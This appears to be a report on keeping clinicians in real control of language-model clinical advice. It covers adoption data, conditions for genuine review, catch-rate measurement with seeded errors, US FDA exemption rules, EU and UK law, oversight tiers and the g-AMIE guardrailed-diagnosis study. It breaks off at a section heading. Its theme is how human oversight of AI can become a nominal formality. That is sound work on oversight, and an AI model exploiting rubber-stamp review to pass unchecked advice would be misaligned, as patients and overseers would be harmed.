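# Keeping clinicians in real control of advice from language models

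## What it means for a clinician to control a model's advice

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care (regulators have their own legal definitions). Hospitals have used it in some form for decades. Much of the newer software runs on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and answer in free text. A doctor can describe a patient to an LLM and get back a list of possible diagnoses, a drug and a dose, or a finished reply to the patient's message.

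The usual safeguard is for a clinician to review the model's advice before anyone acts on it. In real review, the clinician can stop or change wrong advice before it causes harm, and measurement shows that this happens. Nominal review leaves a click or signature in the record but rarely changes wrong advice. Both can look the same in an audit because they leave the same record, so anyone who sets up or evaluates the review needs another way to tell them apart.

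### From drug alerts to language models

The best-known early programs date from the 1970s. One of them, MYCIN, advised on infections using rules that imitated an expert's reasoning, and doctors consulted it as a separate program, as Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues recount in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (2026). Similar rules survive in the drug alerts of modern record systems. If the chart lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor orders amoxicillin, a warning appears. Anyone can read the rule, and the same order always sets off the same warning. A clinician who decides not to follow an alert or recommendation overrides it, and the override may be right or wrong. Rule-based systems tend to produce many alerts, and clinicians who have seen too many irrelevant or false ones pay less attention to the next, an effect known as alert fatigue.

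Risk scores came later. A statistical model uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to calculate a number, such as the chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next few hours. The US federal office for health technology, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used such predictive AI inside their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. A doctor usually can't see how the model reached the number, but the number has one meaning, and a hospital can compare it with what later happened to the patient.

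Advice from a language model is hard to check. One answer may contain a diagnosis, two tests, a dose and a follow-up date, and only the dose may be wrong, so the clinician has to judge each part separately. The model also gives reasons in medical prose that is just as fluent when the conclusion is wrong. Clear writing is therefore very weak evidence of care in a model's answer, though it is some evidence in a colleague's note.

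A language model can also give different advice when asked the same question twice, and Rahdari and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the wording of a question, or the amount and order of the information in it, changed the output. A sepsis score answers one question, but clinicians can ask a language model anything, including many questions that nobody tested. The vendor can also replace the model without changing the screen, and earlier test results would then be for a model the hospital no longer uses.

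Two standard tests for risk scores also apply to language models. External validation means testing a model on patients from a place or time other than those its developers used. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live patient data without showing its output to the clinicians giving care. Before testing a language model, someone must decide what counts as a wrong answer, and the tests must be repeated when the model changes.

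### The forms in use in late 2026

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were only aware of such tools. The most common application was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 19% reported using AI to draft replies to patients and 17% to help with diagnosis. These figures are self-reported and don't show how often physicians use each tool.

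Usage logs give a firmer picture of how clinicians use question-answering tools. OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and writes answers from it for clinicians. In a study published in *JAMA* in October, Vishal Patel and colleagues examined about 270 million queries that some 950,000 US clinicians sent to it between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Of the queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Treatment made up 33.1% of physicians' questions. Most published evaluations of such tools instead test diagnosis and examination questions, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary for Swiss doctors. The tools' reliability on treatment questions, their most common use, is therefore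 largely unknown.

Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the study, which did not measure whether the answers were right. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) quotes the accompanying editorial's warning that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit." The study does show that the habit is widespread, and it can spread without a hospital deciding anything. Nicholas Gavin, an emergency doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, saw a resident and two medical students open the free app within seconds of meeting a puzzling patient. He soon learned that a third of Mount Sinai's 9,000 doctors already used it regularly, according to a New York Times article in the Miami Herald.

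Other tools give advice inside the electronic health record, where the software can read the patient's chart. Epic, a large US vendor of record systems, launched one called Ergo Visit in August 2026. It summarizes the patient's data and guides the clinician through an outpatient visit. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it, and five physicians elsewhere were piloting it, according to *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026). That same month Abridge, known for software that writes visit notes, extended its chart-connected decision support across more than 300 health systems, according to *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026). That figure comes from a vendor's announcement and measures availability, which may far exceed actual use.

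The best count of hospitals, a 2024 survey of 2,174 in the US, is already old. It found that 31.5% had generative AI (the broader class of AI that includes language models) inside the record and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year (Becker's Hospital Review, *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*). The two kinds of tool are also becoming harder to tell apart. In December 2026, OpenEvidence announced a version that works with any record system and has no license fee (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration*).

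Drafted replies work differently because the clinician doesn't request them. When a clinician opens a patient's message in the hospital's portal, a draft is already waiting. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Changes to the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, which gave staff more to read. Clinicians may ignore a draft without judging it, or send it unread, so the low rate of use isn't evidence of careful review.

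### Five conditions for real review

Review by a clinician can work only if the clinician has time, access to the evidence, the skill to judge it, the authority to refuse the advice, and a place in the workflow where refusal still matters. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another, so extra time doesn't help a reviewer who can't open the chart. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from AMIA, the US professional society for medical informatics, similarly argues that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard unless people with the relevant expertise have power at the right points in the system.

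Checking a model's answer takes longer than the few seconds needed to read it. When Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases, the clinicians gave the model plenty of detail, then scanned its answer for one confirming cue and moved on. The study is too small to show how common this is on a ward, but it suggests that clinicians will only read the answers if their schedules leave no time to check them.

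Evidence here means the laboratory results, notes and guideline passages behind the advice. Many tools now attach references, which help, but according to the French commentary, the *JAMA* editorial cautions that a citation does not validate a statement. The reviewer still has to check whether the source supports the statement and whether the statement fits this patient.

Skill looks like the weakest part of clinicians' control in current use. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of clinicians' questions to OpenEvidence fell outside their own field, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Among surgeons, 70% of queries were on nonsurgical topics. The emergency figure is probably high partly because emergency doctors treat every kind of illness. Still, people ask about what they don't know, and a surgeon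 who has to look up the dose of a thyroid drug can't check the answer from memory.

Authority means that the reviewer can reject the model's advice without asking permission, writing a long justification or having it held against them. A nurse who needs a doctor's signature to depart from the advice, but not to follow it, has very little authority.

The last condition is that clinicians review a reply before the patient reads it, while they can still correct or stop it. Some products are also shortening the time between advice and action. In October 2026, Epic released a feature that lets its AI agents perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Some refusals need to come before the tool gives any advice. A clinician can reject one piece of advice, but usually only the hospital can withdraw the tool,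 so AMIA also wants people with real power over its design, approval and later monitoring.

### One case, reviewed twice

A hypothetical 71-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. A model in his health record system suggests a blood thinner and correctly explains his stroke risk. But its summary leaves out a scanned letter from another hospital, which reports that he had a brain bleed six weeks ago. That is a strong reason not to start the drug until a specialist has weighed the risks.

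In the version where control is only nominal, the doctor is running late and the model's suggestion comes with a ready-made order. Its explanation is sound but incomplete. The doctor reads it, agrees and clicks "accept", and the pharmacy dispenses the drug. An auditor would later find a completed review by a qualified doctor.

Now suppose the clinic allows several minutes to review any new high-risk drug, and the screen lists the documents the model did not read. The doctor knows to check for past bleeding before prescribing a blood thinner, so they open the letter. They then refuse the order with one click, before it reaches the pharmacy, and call a neurologist.

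One good catch doesn't prove that the clinic's review is real, though. To show that, the clinic needs to measure its catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects or stops. Nobody knows how many errors the real outputs contain, so one way to measure the rate is with seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs that the hospital places among real ones under safeguards. If reviewers correct or stop 13 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is 65%.

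### Measuring alerts and reviewers

Three older measures describe how well an alert separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alert fires. Specificity is the share of patients without it for whom the alert does not fire. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is:

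positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Here is the same invented sepsis alert in two places.

| | General wards | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 200 |
| True alerts | 16 | 160 |
| False alerts | 98 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
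| Positive predictive value | 14% | 67% |

On the wards, six out of seven alerts are false, even though the alert is just as sensitive and specific there as in intensive care. A ward nurse who has learned to doubt it is being fairly reasonable.

The opposite habit is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. It can lead to two kinds of error, and experiments have produced both. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, such as when a model proposes an adult dose for a small child and the doctor prescribes it. In an error of omission, the clinician misses a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a chart summary leaves out a spot on last year's lung scan. The doctor would once have read the scan reports but now relies on the summary, and nobody orders the follow-up. Errors of omission are harder to address when designing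 a review, because the clinician has no wrong sentence on the screen to object to.

A hospital can score its reviewers much as it scores an alert. Suppose a model gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%, but also rejects 95 of the 950 that were right. Only 30 of the 125 overrides, or 24%, were therefore correct. Wrong advice made up 5% of what the model produced and makes up about 2.3% of what the reviewer let through. Whether the review helped patients overall depends on how dangerous the 30 errors were and on what the other 95 patients got instead, which may have been just as good or much worse.

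Reviewers can fail by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, and reducing one error can easily increase the other. A reviewer who refused all 1,000 suggestions would have a perfect catch rate but make the model useless. A reviewer's catch rate therefore means little unless the hospital also knows how much right advice that reviewer rejected.

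## Finding out what regulators require and what they have checked

Before a hospital designs its review, it needs to know whether anyone other than the vendor has tested the product. In the US, quite possibly nobody has. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support. One condition of the exemption is that the clinician can check the advice, so it depends partly on the review that the hospital has not yet set up.

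### Four criteria for exemption in the US

Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the statute. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and therefore not binding. The examples below come from that document.

| What the statute requires | Meets the criterion | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not analyze medical images or signals | Uses a single blood glucose result from the laboratory | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
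| It works from medical information, such as chart entries or guidelines | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses a file of gene variants from a sequencing machine |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatment options for atrial fibrillation | Sounds an alarm for sepsis |
| It enables the professional to independently review the basis of the recommendation | Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches the guideline | Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without making clear what data it used |

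Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion, so it is a device. A language model that reads only typed questions and chart text meets the first criterion. Whether it meets the second is less certain, because the FDA expects reference material to be independently verified, and general models are trained on a lot of unverified text.

### What independent review requires of a product

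Under the fourth criterion, the maker must intend the software to let clinicians review the basis of its advice, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment. The FDA recommends four steps for meeting this criterion, but makers may use another approach.

The maker starts by stating what the product is for, who should use it and for which patients. The task must also leave time for thought. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because the clinician probably can't review the basis for the advice in time. Next, the maker lists the data that the software needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be. It then describes in plain language how it developed and validated the software. The description covers the general method, the patients in the data and the study results, so that clinicians can judge whether the findings apply to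 their own patients. Finally, the output itself shows the relevant facts about the patient and what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value, or the unread documents listed in the brain bleed case.

The mammogram example in the table shows how demanding the FDA's reading can be. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, the software's label states its purpose and users, and the decision isn't urgent. The software still fails because the clinician can't tell which chart data it used, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables drove the recommendation. In another example, a tool that ranks depression treatments fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify which of those studies best match the patient.

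It is unclear how a language model would pass this test. The guidance doesn't address AI, as the law firm Covington points out, or chatbots for clinicians. A model can list the chart entries it used and link to a guideline, which lets a clinician check the advice against evidence. But the model also generates the reasons it gives, and they may not reflect how it reached the answer. A vendor that offers those reasons as the basis of the recommendation has a weak case.

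### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026, to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented it as cutting unnecessary regulation, but Covington found that it kept many existing policies.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA took the statute's plural word "recommendations" to mean a list of options, so software that named one treatment counted as a device. The agency still reads the law that way, but it now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, software may, for example, name one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous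 antibiotics.

The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", so the developer, or even the model itself, may decide that no alternative is worth mentioning. If the model has overlooked a kidney problem that makes another antibiotic the better choice, the doctor reviewing its advice will see no sign of this on the screen. Listing more options can also weaken review, because a doctor who sees five options, four of them padding, soon learns to take the top one.

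The other change concerns time pressure. The 2022 guidance used the third criterion to exclude software for time-critical decisions, and critics said this exclusion had no basis in the statute. The FDA now considers time pressure under independent review, where it also discusses automation bias. It argues that this bias grows when a decision is urgent because the clinician has no time to consider anything else.

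Little changed in practice, and an alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device. The FDA can also treat two otherwise identical products differently if one is for more urgent situations. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble may qualify for enforcement discretion, but it is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain may also qualify, but not if the pain follows an injury that may need immediate treatment. The FDA has not said exactly when a decision becomes time-critical.

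### Is the chance to review enough?

A vendor may argue that the advice is reviewed because the clinician has the information, the training and the final decision. This argument has some merit, since nobody expects the FDA to approve textbooks and a vendor can't make doctors read the information they are given. A clinician who can see the guideline, the patient's data and the gaps in that data is also much better placed to judge the advice than one who sees only an answer.

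But the statutory criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible, so a product can meet it even if no user ever opens the supporting material. The FDA comes closest to considering users' behavior when it notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. Such tests would show what people can do with the screen, which may be very different from what they do at the end of a long clinic. Rahdari and colleagues observed clinicians who had the whole answer in front of them and still looked for one confirming cue.

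The FDA's position on urgent decisions also counts against the vendor's argument. If a lack of time prevents review in an emergency, it also prevents review by a doctor who has under a minute for each patient message. The FDA considers how urgent the decision is but not how crowded the doctor's schedule is, which the hospital controls. A chance to review is therefore necessary for real review but not sufficient.

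### When no regulator has tested the product

A vendor can decide for itself that its software is exempt, and then the FDA doesn't review it. A hospital should ask the vendor to state in writing whether each function is exempt, is a device under enforcement discretion, or has FDA authorization. One product can combine exempt functions with device functions, so authorization of one feature doesn't show that the FDA has reviewed a chat box in the same product. Even an authorized function may be untested for the patients or task the hospital intends it for.

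If the vendor claims the exemption, the hospital can ask for everything the FDA recommends for independent review, including the validation results and how the screen reports missing data. The vendor should have this ready. If it doesn't, clinicians probably can't review the advice properly, and the exemption is in doubt.

Such information may become harder to get. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports the Medical Group Management Association's concern that a proposed rule, HTI-5, would affect federal transparency requirements for decision support that now benefit medical practices. A hospital can protect itself by writing the same disclosures into its contract, along with notice of every model change. It also has to do the testing that no regulator did, on its own patients and before clinicians see the advice.

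### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA has begun to consider how it would test generative AI that counts as a device. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. It leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away, and the discussion paper doesn't settle which functions are devices.

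Very few such devices exist. MedTech Dive reported after the paper came out that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, cites a product called UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. The two accounts may simply differ on whether that counts as regulated use of generative AI. Either way, a hospital that buys a general medical chatbot in late 2026 should not expect the FDA to have tested it.

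The paper's framework for risk has two axes. The first is what the function does, which ranges from giving general information, through directing the user to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. In the examples that Innolitics reproduces, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, although both only give information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

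The framework's first axis treats supervision as protection. Adrienne Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the framework to the standard method for assessing medical device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a function becomes more autonomous, it gets less oversight and harm becomes more likely. By the same reasoning, a function whose supervisor approves everything should rank with the autonomous ones. When a maker applies to the FDA, it can't know whether supervisors at a particular hospital will do this, so the hospital has good reason to measure how often its own clinicians catch wrong advice.

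The FDA's approach to testing before sale borrows from how doctors are trained and examined. The first stage is benchmarking, or running large numbers of test cases without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognizing emergencies, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses by weight or kidney function, and giving stable answers when a question is repeated or reworded. It places automation bias under communication. The FDA would test the finished product as users will see it, not just the underlying model.

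The second stage, clinical confirmation, could use any of five methods:

- running the product on past patients' data
- a silent trial, which the FDA calls shadow deployment
- encounters with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge the product's output on real cases
- a prospective study, in some cases a randomized trial

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every product. Tests on past data and silent trials can't show whether clinicians catch errors, because no clinician is acting on the output. A product could pass both without anyone checking that clinicians stop most of its errors, even if its error rate is acceptable only when they do.

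The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Makers could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, whose clients would save money under such a trade, argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is a fair point about software that changes often, but patients would encounter the failures first, and the monitoring has to be good enough to detect them. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered this kind of trade before in other guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

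### How doctors, hospitals and industry replied

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is about who should be responsible for the product. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance because the groups believe the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Hospitals had already taken a similar position on AI devices in general. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked for risk-based standards for measuring vendors' products after hospitals start using them.

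The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Its delegates had earlier adopted the position that AI should assist and not decide, and that physician oversight is essential wherever AI takes part in patient care, according to the American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Doctors can consistently ask for the final say over a patient's care and for makers to answer for the product. But a maker can't supervise a hospital's reviewers. If the product is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewers miss most of those, the vendor can fix the first problem and only the hospital can fix the second. (A later section takes up the legal liability of the individual clinician.)

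Industry's main concern is how the FDA would apply its framework. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) gives the views of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, developers of AI models and health systems. The Chamber supports the two axes for thinking about risk but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It fears that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design around the categories. It also rejects broad claims of "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. Such tests would also suit hospitals, since a score for one task is much easier to compare with local results than a general grade.

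The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants the consequences axis to account for any person who reviews the output before the clinical action, including that person's qualifications. This is reasonable if the reviewer catches errors, but qualifications alone don't show that they do, and a maker could get a lower risk rating for a review that exists only on paper.

Manufacturers have mostly argued that the FDA needs no new system. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, considered the agency's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. In an earlier consultation on monitoring, device companies again preferred existing frameworks, while patients asked for stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, according to Healthcare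 Dive.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias. The Act mentions this risk particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, as clinical decision support does.

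Awareness is a modest goal, because a doctor can know all about automation bias and still miss a wrong dose. Article 26 also requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could well include time. But neither article sets what share of errors these people must catch or requires anyone to measure it.

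The EU's AI Act applies to medical software through device law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. An AI product that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and its maker can show that it meets both laws in a single procedure. EU device law has no exemption like the American one for advice that a clinician can check, so a product that is free of device regulation in the United States may still need an outside assessment in the EU. An American hospital can ask to see the European documents.

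The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Hospitals should check the current consolidated text for the exact date and any change in how the Act treats medical devices. Device law applies in the meantime, so a product may already have passed an outside assessment, though not one based on Article 14.

### The UK and US states

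In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software with a medical purpose as a device. Makers of products in the lowest risk class can declare their own compliance, so registration with the agency doesn't prove that anyone else has tested the product. In England, an NHS standard called DCB0160 also requires the organization that installs the software to have a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case. Many safety cases will presumably name clinician review as a protection against wrong advice, and measuring how often clinicians catch such advice would provide good evidence for that claim.

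UK data protection law makes a distinction similar to the one between real and nominal review. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so a signature alone may not be enough to keep a decision out of that category. Significant decisions that are solely automated require safeguards.

Some US states directly require review by a clinician. Texas law (SB 1188) lets practitioners use AI for recommendations on diagnosis and treatment if they review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. A 2025 Illinois law on therapy bars AI from producing treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. California's SB 1120, which applies to insurers, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. None of these laws sets a minimum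 time for review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

Under California's AB 3030, when a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must say so and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can leave out this notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. If a doctor approves a drafted reply after a glance and the clinic counts that as review, the patient receives unchecked advice without the notice.

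## Choosing which advice is reviewed, by whom and when

Laws that require clinicians to review a model's advice mostly let hospitals decide which advice is reviewed, by whom and when. One arrangement will rarely suit every use of a model, because clinicians can't read all its output with equal care and reviews must happen early enough to prevent harm.

### Four forms of oversight

Clinicians can approve every output before anyone acts on it, review a selected share, supervise the software and step in when necessary, or audit its work afterward. The table compares these options for an invented clinic where a model produces 500 outputs a day and a proper check takes two minutes.

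| Form of oversight | Harm it can still prevent | Clinician time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Harm from any error the reviewer notices | 16.7 hours |
| Review of a selected share (here 20%) | Harm from errors in the selected outputs | 3.3 hours |
| Supervision with power to intervene | Harm that develops slowly enough for someone to stop it | Varies with the number of interventions, and someone must always be available |
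| Audit afterward (here 5%) | Repeats of an error, and sometimes later harm to the same patient | 50 minutes |

Approving every output would take two full-time clinicians. If the clinic sets aside four hours instead, each output gets 29 seconds, which is probably too little for a real review.

Reviewing a selected share of outputs can stop more errors than hurriedly approving all of them. Suppose the clinic's rules select the 20% of outputs that contain 60% of the errors, and reviewers with enough time catch 70% of the errors in that group. They stop 42% of all errors, while rushed reviewers who look at every output might catch only 30%. This advantage depends on how outputs are selected. If the clinic reviews only those the model marks as uncertain, errors made with high confidence won't be reviewed, so the clinic also needs to check a random sample of the rest.

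Supervision suits actions that take time, such as an infusion that runs for hours, because a nurse can stop them partway, which isn't possible with an injection. An audit usually comes too late to help the first patient, although finding a wrong 90-day prescription on the third day still helps that patient. Small audits also miss rare errors. If one prescription in 200 is wrong and an auditor checks 50 a month, there is a 78% chance that a month's sample contains no wrong prescriptions.

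### A procedure for assigning each use

AMIA holds that the need for human oversight rises with the potential for harm, and that systems acting on their own should get the most regulatory scrutiny, but it doesn't divide uses into tiers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the prescribing pilots described below, also considers whether the harm can be undone. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer becomes greater and harder to reverse.

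Both principles are sensible, but a hospital also has to know whether a reviewer could do the job. It can ask four questions about each use, in order, considering the worst realistic output rather than the average one.

1. **How severe is the harm if the advice is wrong and nobody notices?** If it could be serious, start with approval of every output.
2. **Can someone undo the harm?** If the harm is minor and somebody would soon notice and correct it, an audit is enough. If it is minor but could go unnoticed for months, review a selected share.
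3. **How long is there between the advice and the action?** If a proper check takes longer than that, prior approval will delay care or become a formality. Use supervision, and let the software add to care, for example by calling a nurse, but never withhold it.
4. **Can the reviewer check the advice with the evidence at hand?** If not, none of the four forms will work. Change what the software produces, send it to someone who can check it, or don't use it.

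The answer to the last question also largely determines who should review the advice. A pharmacist can check a dose against kidney function faster than most doctors, and a message about parking doesn't need a cardiologist. Someone other than the reviewer should decide which form of review to use, so that a busy reviewer can't move a use from approval to audit just by working faster. AMIA separates the clinical "loop", where a clinician accepts or rejects advice, from three others: design, governance (who approves the tool and on what evidence) and learning (who monitors it and manages updates).

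### Three uses

**A drafted reply about a test result.** A patient who takes spironolactone, a drug that raises potassium, has a high potassium result. The model's draft describes it as "a little high" and suggests repeating the test at the next visit. High potassium can disturb the heart rhythm, which may be fatal, and a patient reassured by the draft would have no reason to call back. The reply can usually wait at least a few hours, and a clinician who can see the result and the drug list can check the draft in a minute or two. So a clinician, preferably the one who ordered the test, should approve every such reply before the patient sees it. A clinic might later review only a selected share of some types of reply, such as those reporting normal cholesterol to patients on no treatment. A fixed rule should identify which replies qualify, because a model that misreads a result could also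 misjudge whether it is normal.

A model suggests the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a woman with a bladder infection, but her kidneys work too poorly for the drug to be a good choice. Doctors can easily correct some antibiotic errors by switching drugs when the laboratory identifies the bacteria, often two or three days later, but an allergic reaction to the first dose is harder to reverse. Every recommendation should therefore need the prescriber's approval, with allergies, kidney function and earlier cultures on the screen, and a pharmacist should check unusual doses. Someone should also review the choice when the culture results arrive. If the patient may have sepsis, waiting for a pharmacist could do more harm than a prescribing error, so the doctor at the bedside should order the first dose from the hospital's standard protocol and the pharmacist should review the choice before the next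 one.

Two days after surgery, a hospital patient's heart rate is rising and his blood pressure is falling. The software alerts the nurse, suggests that he is dehydrated and recommends intravenous fluids. The alert should reach the nurse without anyone's approval, because a delay could be fatal and a false alert takes only a few minutes to check. The nurse can supervise it by examining the patient and deciding whether to call the emergency team. A doctor at the bedside should approve the treatment advice, since fluids would be harmful if the patient's heart is failing. The software must not cancel a call to the emergency team or make the nurses' routine checks less frequent, because staff need those checks to find the patients it misses.

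### A model that takes the history and withholds its advice

Approval before action takes less of a clinician's time if the software does the slow part of the work first. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, tested this arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their system, guardrailed-AMIE or g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but must not offer a diagnosis or treatment for that person. A separate software agent screens each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. The system then writes a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

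A primary care doctor later reviews all this in an interface that the team designed with 10 outpatient doctors. It shows the interview transcript beside the note and the draft message. The doctor can edit the note and message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient should have received no individual advice before then.

Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the 20 doctors and the 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants were barred from giving advice, and they wrote the same kind of note. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, oversaw the cases without knowing who or what had conducted the interview. Independent doctors rated the results.

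| Share of scenarios | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct (graded by an AI model) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Raters judged overall quality after oversight favorably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

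The raters approved of the overseer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, compared with 40.0% and 28.3% in the control groups. They usually complained that the overseer hadn't edited the note appropriately. Treatment plans were weak in all three groups. Those from g-AMIE covered 38.5% of the recommended next steps, and those from the control groups covered 32.9% and 34.1%.

The overseers' edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses are more worrying for anyone relying on approval. Raters judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13, so leaving every diagnosis alone would have been better on this measure. Overseers also made useful changes, such as adding advice to seek more urgent care and removing invented details. But they often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis, which the next clinician would need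 in order to check it.

Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation. But the consultation times came from an earlier study, so differences between the studies could explain some of the saving. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were wordier.

The simulation also favored the software. Clinicians had to interview patients by text while withholding all advice, which they don't normally do, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates how well clinicians perform. The overseers were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient, but they knew that no real patient could be harmed. The study also placed no known errors in the notes, so it can't measure what share of errors the overseers would catch. It is fairly good evidence that a doctor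 can review a prepared case faster than they can conduct a full consultation, but poor evidence that the doctor's approval makes the case safer.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

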